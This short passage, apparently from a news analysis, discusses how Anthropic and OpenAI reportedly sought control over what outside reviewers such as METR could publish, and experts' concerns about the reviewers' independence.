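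Companies also have some control over how hard that test will be. CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, before Anthropic became more open in the talks. Experts told Reuters they were worried about the reviewers' independence because the two companies choose them. METR now works inside both companies. Few groups have its expertise, which gives it some bargaining power, but a company unhappy with METR could still narrow the next agreement without asking it to change a finding.
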